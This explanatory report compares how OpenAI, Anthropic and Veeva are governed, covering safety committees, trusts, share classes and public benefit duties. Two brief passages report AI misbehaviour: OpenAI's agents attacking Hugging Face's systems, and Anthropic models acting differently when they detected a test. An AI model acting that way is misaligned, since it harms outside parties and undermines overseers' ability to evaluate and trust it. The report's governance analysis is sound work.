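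Critics reply that people rarely police themselves well. Suppose the company's board approves a campaign against a safety law that would cost OpenAI $1 billion. If lobbying falls outside the mission-only rule, the directors are allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's board must then consider, based only on the mission, whether those directors should keep their seats. Nine of its eleven members would be judging their own decision. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, could object, but they would need four of the nine to join them for a majority.

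*Not For Private Gain* concludes that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". That power might even make their positions more secure, since it protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman".

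Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in October 2025. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody has seen it impose its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive but could not keep him out.

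If the Foundation had to meet section 4943(g)'s limit on overlapping boards, at least six of its directors would have to stay off the company's board, instead of two. But even a completely separate board would have a financial conflict, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. The warrant adds to this conflict because it pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly.

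### The first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified under oath in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. A committee that only approved what managers wanted would not have made these requests. But Kolter did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether the risks were serious.

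In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and doubts that OpenAI put the mission first in the decisions that led to it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC took part in those decisions or heard about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August announced new safeguards and steps to slow model training.

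The SSC may not have enough help to investigate such matters. Its members are part-time directors, and OpenAI employs thousands of people. By September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive. It had hired staff to make grants, but there was no public sign that it employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

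The Foundation could probably fix this if its directors wanted to. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.

Not For Private Gain also checked 20 commitments from the agreements in September 2026. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five, and presumed that it was keeping another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the independent majority and the supply of resources to the Foundation. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, so its "potentially broken" ratings are accusations for the attorneys general to examine. The eight presumptions also show that the public can check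 few of the promises.

The annual report should have made checking easier, but OpenAI had not published the first one by early September 2026. It does not appear to have published it since, although the agreements were a year old by late October.

Bonta had promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and his office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another investigation, by 42 state attorneys general, covers how OpenAI handles user safety, user data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Most of these officials have no special authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. California's inquiry could become the first real test of the memorandum if Bonta asks whether the company's directors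 followed the mission-only rule.

### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

The attorneys general chose not to block OpenAI's restructuring, but Elon Musk sought to block it through a lawsuit. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported during the trial on Musk's accusation that Altman "stole a charity". The verdict for OpenAI ended Musk's claims and left the new structure in place.

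Musk was a founder and major donor, yet he did not win the right to enforce OpenAI's mission. Before the trial, Obsolete noted that the judge thought she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. His defeat leaves open whether another donor could succeed with different evidence or a written gift agreement. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with clear authority to enforce the charity's purpose. The case did not test whether OpenAI is keeping its 2025 promises.

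Testimony and court documents from the trial made more of OpenAI's governance public, including Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation and the rule on dismissing the chief executive.

### What a stock market listing would change

On the day of the restructuring, Altman said a public listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI because it needed so much capital. The company filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

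A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The memorandum has no exception for listed companies, and the Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to let new investors vote in the election of directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

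If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably count as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, since the Foundation alone chooses its directors. The exchange would not require a majority of independent directors, but the memorandum would still require one. Audit committee members would have to meet the exchange's test of independence, which sets fixed limits on payments. OpenAI would also have to disclose much more about its directors' business ties, as Meta does before each annual meeting.

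More stockholders could sue over how the directors balance competing interests. The stake needed to sue would fall from about $10 billion (2% of OpenAI's value in October 2025) to $2 million. Stockholders who sue are likely to want more attention to profit, although the law's safe harbour would protect directors from most of these suits.

If the SSC halted a major release, investors would also react publicly, and the share price could fall the same day, reducing the value of the Foundation's assets and employees' savings. The directors would have to ignore the fall, but in 2023 employees and investors showed how much pressure they could put on the board without having any votes on it.

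### Proposals to require safety committees by law

OpenAI's safety committee exists because the nonprofit's board created it and two attorneys general insisted on keeping it. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. They think unusual structures such as OpenAI's create conflicts of interest of their own, and a legal requirement would also apply to companies that never promised to serve the public.

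The value of such a committee would depend on who chose its members and whether it could stop a release. If Congress or a state imposed the same rule on Meta, Zuckerberg could still remove every director on the committee. OpenAI's committee is better protected because it answers to a charity's board that investors cannot elect.

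## Anthropic's trust that elects directors

Investors cannot elect most of Anthropic's directors either, although no charity controls the company. Four of its seven board seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees who own no Anthropic stock. The company's seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors and have some influence over one of the trust's four seats.

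### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. The trust would not elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic explained the final version in 2023.

The company's argument was about externalities, the good or bad effects a deal has on people who never agreed to it. Factory smoke, for example, harms neighbours who buy nothing from the factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including threats to national security and to humanity, and that the law had not caught up.

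Anthropic also thought that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough, because a PBC's directors still answer only to stockholders. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme events. They could, for instance, make sure managers had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor might release a model first. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in everyday business, where it believes profit and the public benefit usually go together. Years without a crisis therefore provide little evidence about whether the trust works.

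### The trust's legal form and powers

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it serves a stated aim rather than holding property for particular people, as most private trusts do. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and its public benefit. They therefore cannot disregard investors, whereas the directors of the OpenAI Foundation owe their duty to a charitable mission.

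The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The share has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, and it pays nothing.

The company must also warn the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. On loops's reading, however, the trust receives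 only a warning and would have to stop the action through the directors it elects.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much like the directors of a self-perpetuating charity.

The first trustees had close ties to charity and policy research. Neil "Buddy" Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl ran the charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was their specialist in AI alignment.

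Only Shah remains, as chair. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms around the time that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, as Anthropic announced, and Cuéllar had also left by October 2026. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment less than a month before the company went public. Bernanke had joined in July, so two of the four sitting trustees had served for less than five months at the time of the listing, and the fifth seat was empty.

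When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees hold no equity in the company. This removes one motive to favour profit, but reveals little about how much they know about AI or how willing they would be to confront the company's managers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' careers support his conclusion, since none of the four has worked mainly on AI safety, as Christiano had.

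Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also pointed out that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. They may have picked people who shared the mission, but the founders' involvement raises doubts about the trust's independence.

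### How the trust won a majority

The trust's right to elect directors grew as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. One milestone was $6 billion in total fundraising, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post by someone who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. The company had raised more than twice that by November 2024.

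Directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, said Anthropic had "kinda" kept its promise.

The trust's majority lasted only weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they left it empty for at least five months.

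### The directors

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The directors in its October filing were:

| Director | Career | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Co-founder and president of Anthropic | Stockholders, with the founders holding most of the votes |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Stockholders, with the founders holding most of the votes |
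| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital | Stockholders, with the founders holding most of the votes |
| Reed Hastings (lead independent director) | Co-founder and former chief executive of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
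| Vacant | | The trust |

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected the two Amodeis, who are brother and sister, and holders of preferred stock elected Razavi. In 2023 Anthropic said that a seat for investors would ensure investors' views were "directly represented on the board into the future". The founders now have enough votes to decide who holds that seat too, so Razavi needs their support to keep it.

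The trust's three directors would fit easily on an ordinary technology company's board. All have been chief executives or chief financial officers of very large companies, and none has made a career of studying the harm AI might do. Narasimhan's experience is probably the most relevant, because a drug company must convince regulators that a product is safe before selling it.

People from business, finance and corporate law also hold most of the votes on OpenAI's board. At both companies, a body with a public purpose has filled most board seats with the sort of people investors might have chosen.

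Three appointments are little evidence of what the trustees want. They may have looked for experienced executives who could handle a crisis better than OpenAI's board did in 2023. Two of their appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, also sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

Anthropic's board is therefore unusual because of who its directors answer to, rather than because of their careers. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan answer to trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can remove a Meta director who costs the company money.

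### The founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Three of them carry no right to the company's profits or assets:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
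| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, from one share | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors, through one share | None |

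Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each and sold 956 million of them itself for about $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. Buyers received Class A stock, and Anthropic warned in the October filing that holders of this class "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. If all the other stockholders opposed them, the founders would still win an ordinary vote by 50.1% to 49.9%. Public stockholders can decide the outcome only when the founders cannot form a majority. The Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes.

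Founder control is common among technology companies. Fifteen of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually lose votes as they sell or give away their high-vote shares, but Anthropic's founders do not. They could give away 98% of their stock and keep 50.1% of the votes, and each has promised to give away 80%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

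Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%. If a safety decision halved the share price, each founder would lose billions of dollars, while the trustees would lose nothing.

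The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the company that holds it for 90 days in a row. Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Public stockholders will have more influence over the seats the trust doesn't control, but will not be able to replace all of those directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

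Listing gave public stockholders one new power, because the stake they need to sue over how the directors balance competing interests fell from about $28 billion to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. The PBC law's safe harbour would still defeat most such suits.

Business partners can pressure Anthropic even without votes, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, but Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, as Rijo reports. If Anthropic delayed a major product for safety reasons, it might miss such a target.

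### The seat that the trust does not fully control

The trust can fill three of its board seats on its own. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust nominates the fourth director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. She reports that the founders are likely to control the committee.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, if the committee refuses the trust's choice of director, it can send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if it refuses the trust's attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct.

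This seat could break a tie between the trust's other three directors and the three whom the founders elect. Anthropic describes the trust as electing a majority, which is accurate as long as the committee or the employees accept the trust's choice for this seat. Otherwise, the trust is sure of only three of the seven votes.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, so the trust's power to elect directors has allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

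Giving employees the deciding vote could protect Anthropic's mission or weaken it. Many people join the company because they worry about AI, and employees know more about its models than outside investors do. But employees who own company stock also gain when its price rises. Employees would have a formal vote on the director who could cast the deciding vote on a divided board, so they would not have to threaten to leave to influence the board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

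### What it would take to weaken the trust

In 2023, the trust's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" to protect stockholders from the trustees.

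Anthropic included the failsafe because it regarded the trust as an experiment and doubted anyone could get such a design right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because the company expected higher stakes and less need for corrections.

Who must agree therefore depends on what someone wants to change:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Replacing a director in one of the trust's three unrestricted seats | The trustees |
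| Filling the trust's fourth seat, or removing that director without cause | The trustees and the nominating committee; if the committee refuses, it can ask the employees to vote |
| Replacing one of the other three directors | The founders, if a majority of them agree; otherwise Class A stockholders |
| Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock, under the charter of September 2026 | The trust, together with supermajorities of several other classes of stock |
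| Amending the trust, under the rules described in 2023 | The trustees and stockholders together, or a large supermajority of stockholders alone |

Suppose several large investors think the trust is slowing Anthropic down. They propose a charter amendment that would cut the trust's board seats from four to one.

Before stockholders can vote on the amendment, the board must approve it, which normally takes four votes if all seven seats are full. The three directors elected by stockholders might agree, but they would need at least one of the trust's directors to join them. The director in the fourth seat would be the most likely to do so, since that person may owe the seat partly to the founders or employees.

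The amendment would then go to the stockholders. Public investors would have only 49.9% of the votes, so the founders could defeat it alone, or pass it alone on an ordinary majority vote.

The trust could still veto a charter amendment that would harm the rights of Class T stock, because Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on such amendments and the trust owns the only Class T share. Such an amendment therefore needs the consent of the board, the founders and the trustees.

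The investors might instead try to use the failsafe to get around the trustees. If it required 85% of the votes and counted the founders' 50.1%, the investors would need the founders and about 70% of the remaining votes. If the founders and enough outside investors agreed, the trustees could not stop them.

The founders also have a simpler option that requires no amendment. The nominating committee could refuse the trust's candidate for the fourth seat and hope that the employees side with it. Mowshowitz means this sort of alliance when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

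### Whether the trust is powerless

The 2024 AI Lab Watch blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic was asking the public to rely on a body whose rules it had not published. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, but nobody outside the company knew how many of them would have to agree. If the threshold were low, or if a few large investors held enough stock to meet it, the trustees could act only as long as those investors approved. The post argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust had power, though it did not claim to have proved the trust powerless.

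The same critic later obtained the company's charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause with two alternative thresholds. One required at least half of the company's earliest preferred stock and 75% of the votes of most other preferred stock, among other conditions. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's. The critic doubted that this was the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the separate trust agreement.

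After reading the September 2026 charter, loops came to a similar conclusion. The charter contained nothing that let other stockholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The voting agreement, also unpublished, might commit the trust to appoint certain people. Bilanz's article, published four days before the October filing, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

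The filing and the listing resolved part of the criticism. The trust elected a majority of the directors, although later than it could have and only shortly before the listing. Outside investors now threaten the trust much less because they hold less than half of the votes on most matters. Even an investor who bought every share on the market could not elect a director while the founders voted together.

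But the filing confirmed that others can limit the trust's power. In 2024 the main worry was that Amazon, Google and other investors might overrule the trustees. Since the listing, Anthropic's founders and employees have been better placed to do so. The critic's demand for proof that the trust can do something Anthropic's stockholders dislike remains largely unmet. The trustees have appointed directors, but they are not publicly known to have removed one or forced the company to change a decision.

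In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the failsafe a "kill switch" and see it as a strength. They argue that investors need a way to remove independent guardians of a company's mission, because such guardians can harm both the investors and the mission, as Fried and Reiter think happened at Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2026) reports that the two scholars prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's for this reason.

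Fried and Reiter agree with the AI Lab Watch critic about what the failsafe does. But they worry that trustees will misuse their power, while the critic worried that investors would stop the trustees from using it. Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before Anthropic revealed the founders' share. If that share counts towards the supermajority, investors can use the failsafe only with the founders' help, so it protects investors less.

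### Stopping a dangerous model

Anthropic's trustees can only elect and remove directors, who can then instruct the managers. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt a model's release.

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model within a week and the trustees thought it was too dangerous, the trustees could raise their concerns with the directors, including the two on the safety and risk committee. If all four of the trust's directors agreed with the trustees, the board could order a delay by four votes to three. If the director in the fourth seat sided with the managers, the board would reject the delay by the same margin. The trustees could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and call an employee vote. Anthropic might release the model before the employees voted.

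Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told Ortutay in November that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers. If the trustees disagree with the directors, they have to go to the trouble of removing them, and they may be unable to remove a majority.

It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Delaware law gives the board general authority over the company's business, so it could reserve the decision. Unless it does, managers may decide before the directors discuss it.

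There is some evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. In a letter in the October filing, the founders wrote that they held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for Fortune, credits the company with explaining that decision clearly. But he and the founders describe the delay as the company's own choice, so it does not show whether the trust could have forced reluctant managers to wait.

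Gadinis argues that the trust and the PBC form can shield Anthropic's mission from investors but cannot carry it out. The company also has to set rules, apply them openly, and find and report its failures. He thinks it is weakest at finding and reporting failures. Anthropic warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it does not monitor all the ways people use them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as its AI model Claude writes most of its code.

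Gadinis expects the listing to help, because securities law requires a public company to disclose more and its investors ask more questions. The extra information could also help the trustees, who cannot hold directors responsible for a failure nobody has reported to them.

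## Veeva: a software company that became a public benefit corporation

Anthropic combines PBC status with a trust and a special share for its founders, so it is hard to tell what effect the status has by itself. Veeva Systems is a better test because it adopted the status without either. Veeva sells software that drug companies use to run clinical trials, file applications with regulators and communicate with doctors. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2013 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. In February 2021 it became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, according to its *Veeva Becomes First Public Company to Convert to a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021).

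### The benefit and the reasons for it

Veeva's charter names two public benefits. The company must provide products and services intended to make the industries it serves more productive, and it must create high-quality jobs in the communities where it operates.

A successful software company would probably make its customers more productive and create jobs anyway, because customers buy its software to be more productive and it hires people as it grows. Veeva's stated public benefit will therefore conflict with profit much less often than Anthropic's, which could require holding back a valuable product because it is dangerous.

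Most of the reasons Veeva gave for converting were commercial. Veeva Systems' *Proxy Statement* (2020), a draft of the document sent to stockholders before the vote, says that drug companies may use the company's technology for decades. Veeva thought they would commit more readily to a supplier with a legal duty to consider their interests. It also hoped to recruit better employees, attract funds that favour responsible companies, and perhaps improve its relations with regulators. It did not expect to change any of its financial targets.

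Peter Gassner, Veeva's co-founder and chief executive, also wrote that society depends on new medicines, and that Veeva could not sustain its part in developing them if it pursued only financial returns.

Paul Shawah, a Veeva executive, told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation*, 2021) that the directors' legal duty would change but that "nothing will change from an operations perspective". He traced the idea to 2014. The board formed a committee to study it in September 2020, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Veeva. Delaware had made conversion easier in July 2020 by lowering the required vote from two-thirds of the stock to a simple majority.

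### The vote and the changes that came with it

Stockholders approved the conversion in January 2021 by 255.7 million votes to 2.8 million, according to Veeva Systems' *Form 8-K* (2021). Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, called this 99% support "astonishing" but noted that Veeva had two classes of stock. Class B shares carried ten votes each and about 53% of the total vote, so their owners could have passed the proposal alone.

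Other investors supported it too. Even if every Class B share voted in favour and every vote against came from Class A, about 97% of the Class A votes for or against the proposal were in favour.

Investors gave up little by agreeing. They could still elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and sue. Several other changes over the next few years gave them more power over the board:

- At the same meeting, stockholders ended staggered three-year terms, so every director now faces election every year.
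- Stockholders can now remove a director without cause, although the 2020 proposal required two thirds of the votes.
- A nominee in an uncontested election needs more votes for than against.
- Investors who have held at least 3% of the votes for three years can put a few nominees of their own on the company's ballot.
- Stockholders can call special meetings.
- Class B shares lost their extra votes in 2023, on a date set before the conversion.

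Veeva's directors took on a duty to consider other people's interests just as investors were gaining more power to replace them. At Anthropic, by contrast, public stockholders cannot replace most of the board.

### The board before and after

The same nine directors served immediately before and after the conversion, and six of them were still on the board in May 2026. The figures below come from Veeva Systems' *2021 Annual Report and Proxy Statement* (2021) and *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026).

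| | At the conversion | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 9 | 9 |
| Independent under NYSE rules | 7 | 8 |
| Who elects them | Stockholders, with ten votes for each Class B share | Stockholders, with one vote per share |
| Terms | Three years, staggered | One year |
| Committees | Audit; pay; nominations and governance | The same three, plus cybersecurity |
| Basic yearly pay of an outside director | $50,000 in cash and $200,000 in stock | $275,000 in stock |

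The extra independent director does not mean the board has moved further from management. Matthew Wallach, who co-founded Veeva and was its president until 2019, did not count as independent in 2021 but does now, because enough time has passed since he left the job. His brother still works for Veeva as a product manager. Tim Cabral, Veeva's chief financial officer until 2020, joined the board in 2022 and also counts as independent, although he returned to his old job for more than five months in 2024.

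In 2025, only about 60% of the votes cast supported Wallach's re-election. Veeva attributed this to investors' doubts about his independence and his seat on the nominating and governance committee.

The other directors have careers typical of a technology company's board. Gordon Ritter, the chair, is a venture capitalist who invested early in Veeva. Mark Carges was eBay's chief technology officer, Priscilla Hung was president of a company that makes software for insurers, and Marshall Mohr was chief financial officer of a company that makes surgical robots. Mary Lynne Hedley and Paul Sekhri have led drug companies, so they know the industry that Veeva's public benefit is supposed to help. But both joined before the conversion, and any company selling software to drug makers would want directors like them.

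Cabral, Hung and Mohr joined the board in January 2022 with Tina Hunt, an executive at the animal health company IDEXX, who left the board in 2025. In Veeva Systems' *Veeva Appoints Four New Board Members* (2022), Gassner welcomed the four directors' "range of experience in life sciences and enterprise software". No director represents employees or patients, even though creating good jobs is half of the company's public benefit.

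Veeva's board is an ordinary technology company board in terms of its directors' careers, their pay and who elects them. Becoming a public benefit corporation did not change that.

### What is tied to the public benefit

Veeva reserves no board seat for a representative of the public benefit and has no committee devoted to it. The nominating and governance committee (Hedley, Sekhri and Wallach) oversees the public benefit along with its other work. The committee met four times in the year to January 2026.

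The conversion changed how the company selects and trains directors. The committee now considers whether a candidate could fulfil a PBC director's duties, and candidates must promise to fulfil them. New directors learn about the company's public benefit when they join. These steps make it likely that directors know about these duties, but do not show how much weight directors give them.

Veeva does not tie directors' or executives' pay to the public benefit. Outside directors have received only stock since June 2025, and each must own at least $275,000 of it within three years of joining. Executives receive a cash salary as well as stock, but the share price is the only measure of company performance that affects their pay.

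In 2024 Gassner received options, which Veeva valued at $172 million, to buy 2.65 million shares at $236.90 each. He profits only if the share price is above $236.90 when he exercises them, and in late January 2026 it was $203.92. Veeva says the award's long time span also aligns his interests with the public benefit. But if the share price rose enough, Gassner could earn the full amount even while the quality of Veeva's jobs declined.

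Veeva reports on its public benefit every year, twice as often as the law requires. The board has set four objectives: use technology to improve drug companies' work, give customers more choice of suppliers, create good jobs, and help end non-compete agreements in the United States by 2030. These agreements bar employees from working for a competitor after they leave.

The latest report's evidence on these objectives is mainly about business growth. For example, Veeva's workforce grew by 637 people during the year, and more than 125 customers were using its new sales software. Veeva also offers free software to clinical trial sites, with more than 17,000 active users. The report describes six important decisions that balanced different people's interests, including launching AI products and settling a long dispute with its competitor IQVIA. It does not identify any decision that Veeva expected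 to leave stockholders worse off.

Veeva's campaign against non-compete agreements is the furthest from its ordinary business. In January 2026 it sued Epic Systems, which makes software for hospitals, for using these agreements. A court dismissed the case because Veeva lacked standing under Wisconsin law, and Veeva said it was considering an appeal. Even this campaign fits Veeva's commercial interests, since it does not use non-competes itself and would find it easier to hire from companies that do if they stopped. Veeva had also rejected non-competes before it became a PBC.

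### Legal cover for directors who want it

Defenders of the public benefit corporation argue that it turns a promise into a legal duty. Suz Mac Cormac, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, said that companies' social commitments are often weak and "rarely legally binding", and called Veeva's conversion "monumental".

The duty would matter most if someone tried to buy Veeva. Suppose one bidder offers $200 a share and plans to close several offices, while another offers $190 and promises to keep them open. Veeva has about 163 million shares, so the difference is roughly $1.6 billion. An ordinary corporation's directors would have to seek the best price when selling control. Under the *Drakes Landing* decision, a PBC's directors can give weight to the jobs at those offices and choose the lower bid.

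PBC status gives directors less extra protection outside a sale, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that turns down a harmful contract for the company's long-term good. But a PBC's directors can refuse such a contract even when they expect the refusal to cost stockholders money overall, and they can say so openly.

Stockholders could still reject the $190 bid, because a merger needs their approval. They could also replace all nine directors at the next annual meeting.

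If the board chose the $200 bid, the employees who lost their jobs could not sue over how it had balanced the competing interests unless they owned at least $2 million of stock, or about 9,800 shares at the January 2026 price. Even then, the statute's safe harbour would almost certainly protect a board that had considered the jobs and had no conflict of interest. PBC status therefore helps directors who want to protect employees, but does little to pressure others to do so.

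Lawsuits have added little pressure so far. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs complained about their own losses, and no Delaware court is known to have ordered a PBC to do more for its public benefit.

Stockholders, by contrast, have influenced Veeva without going to court. Two firms that advise investors on how to vote objected to Gassner's options before the 2025 annual meeting, and Ritter, who chairs the pay committee, was re-elected with only about 62% of the votes cast. Over the following year Veeva announced a $2 billion share buyback and agreed to support annual votes on executive pay. It said both steps were partly a response to conversations with stockholders. Customers and employees can complain to management, but they can't vote against a director.

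By January 2026, $100 invested in Veeva five years earlier was worth about $74, while the same sum in a group of similar software companies had grown to $125. But Veeva's annual profit more than doubled between its 2022 and 2026 financial years, and nothing suggests that PBC status caused the poor return. Veeva lists its business strategy, executive pay and returning cash to investors, but not its public benefit, as the subjects that most interested stockholders.

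### Other listed companies with the same status

Lemonade, an insurance company, went public as a PBC in 2020, and the glasses retailer Warby Parker followed in 2021. Lemonade's public benefit involves making charitable giving part of insurance, and Warby Parker's includes access to eye care. Both benefits are more specific than Veeva's, so it would be easier to notice if either company neglected its own.

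Both companies went public with staggered boards, and Warby Parker also had a class of stock with ten votes per share. These features make it harder for outside investors to replace directors, whether or not those directors pursue the public benefit. Ordinary corporations can adopt them too, as Meta did with its high-vote shares.

Veeva recommends the form to companies with a large effect on society, such as developers of AI models, and has praised Anthropic's "meaningful PBC governance process". But the most unusual part of that process is the trust, which does not come with PBC status.

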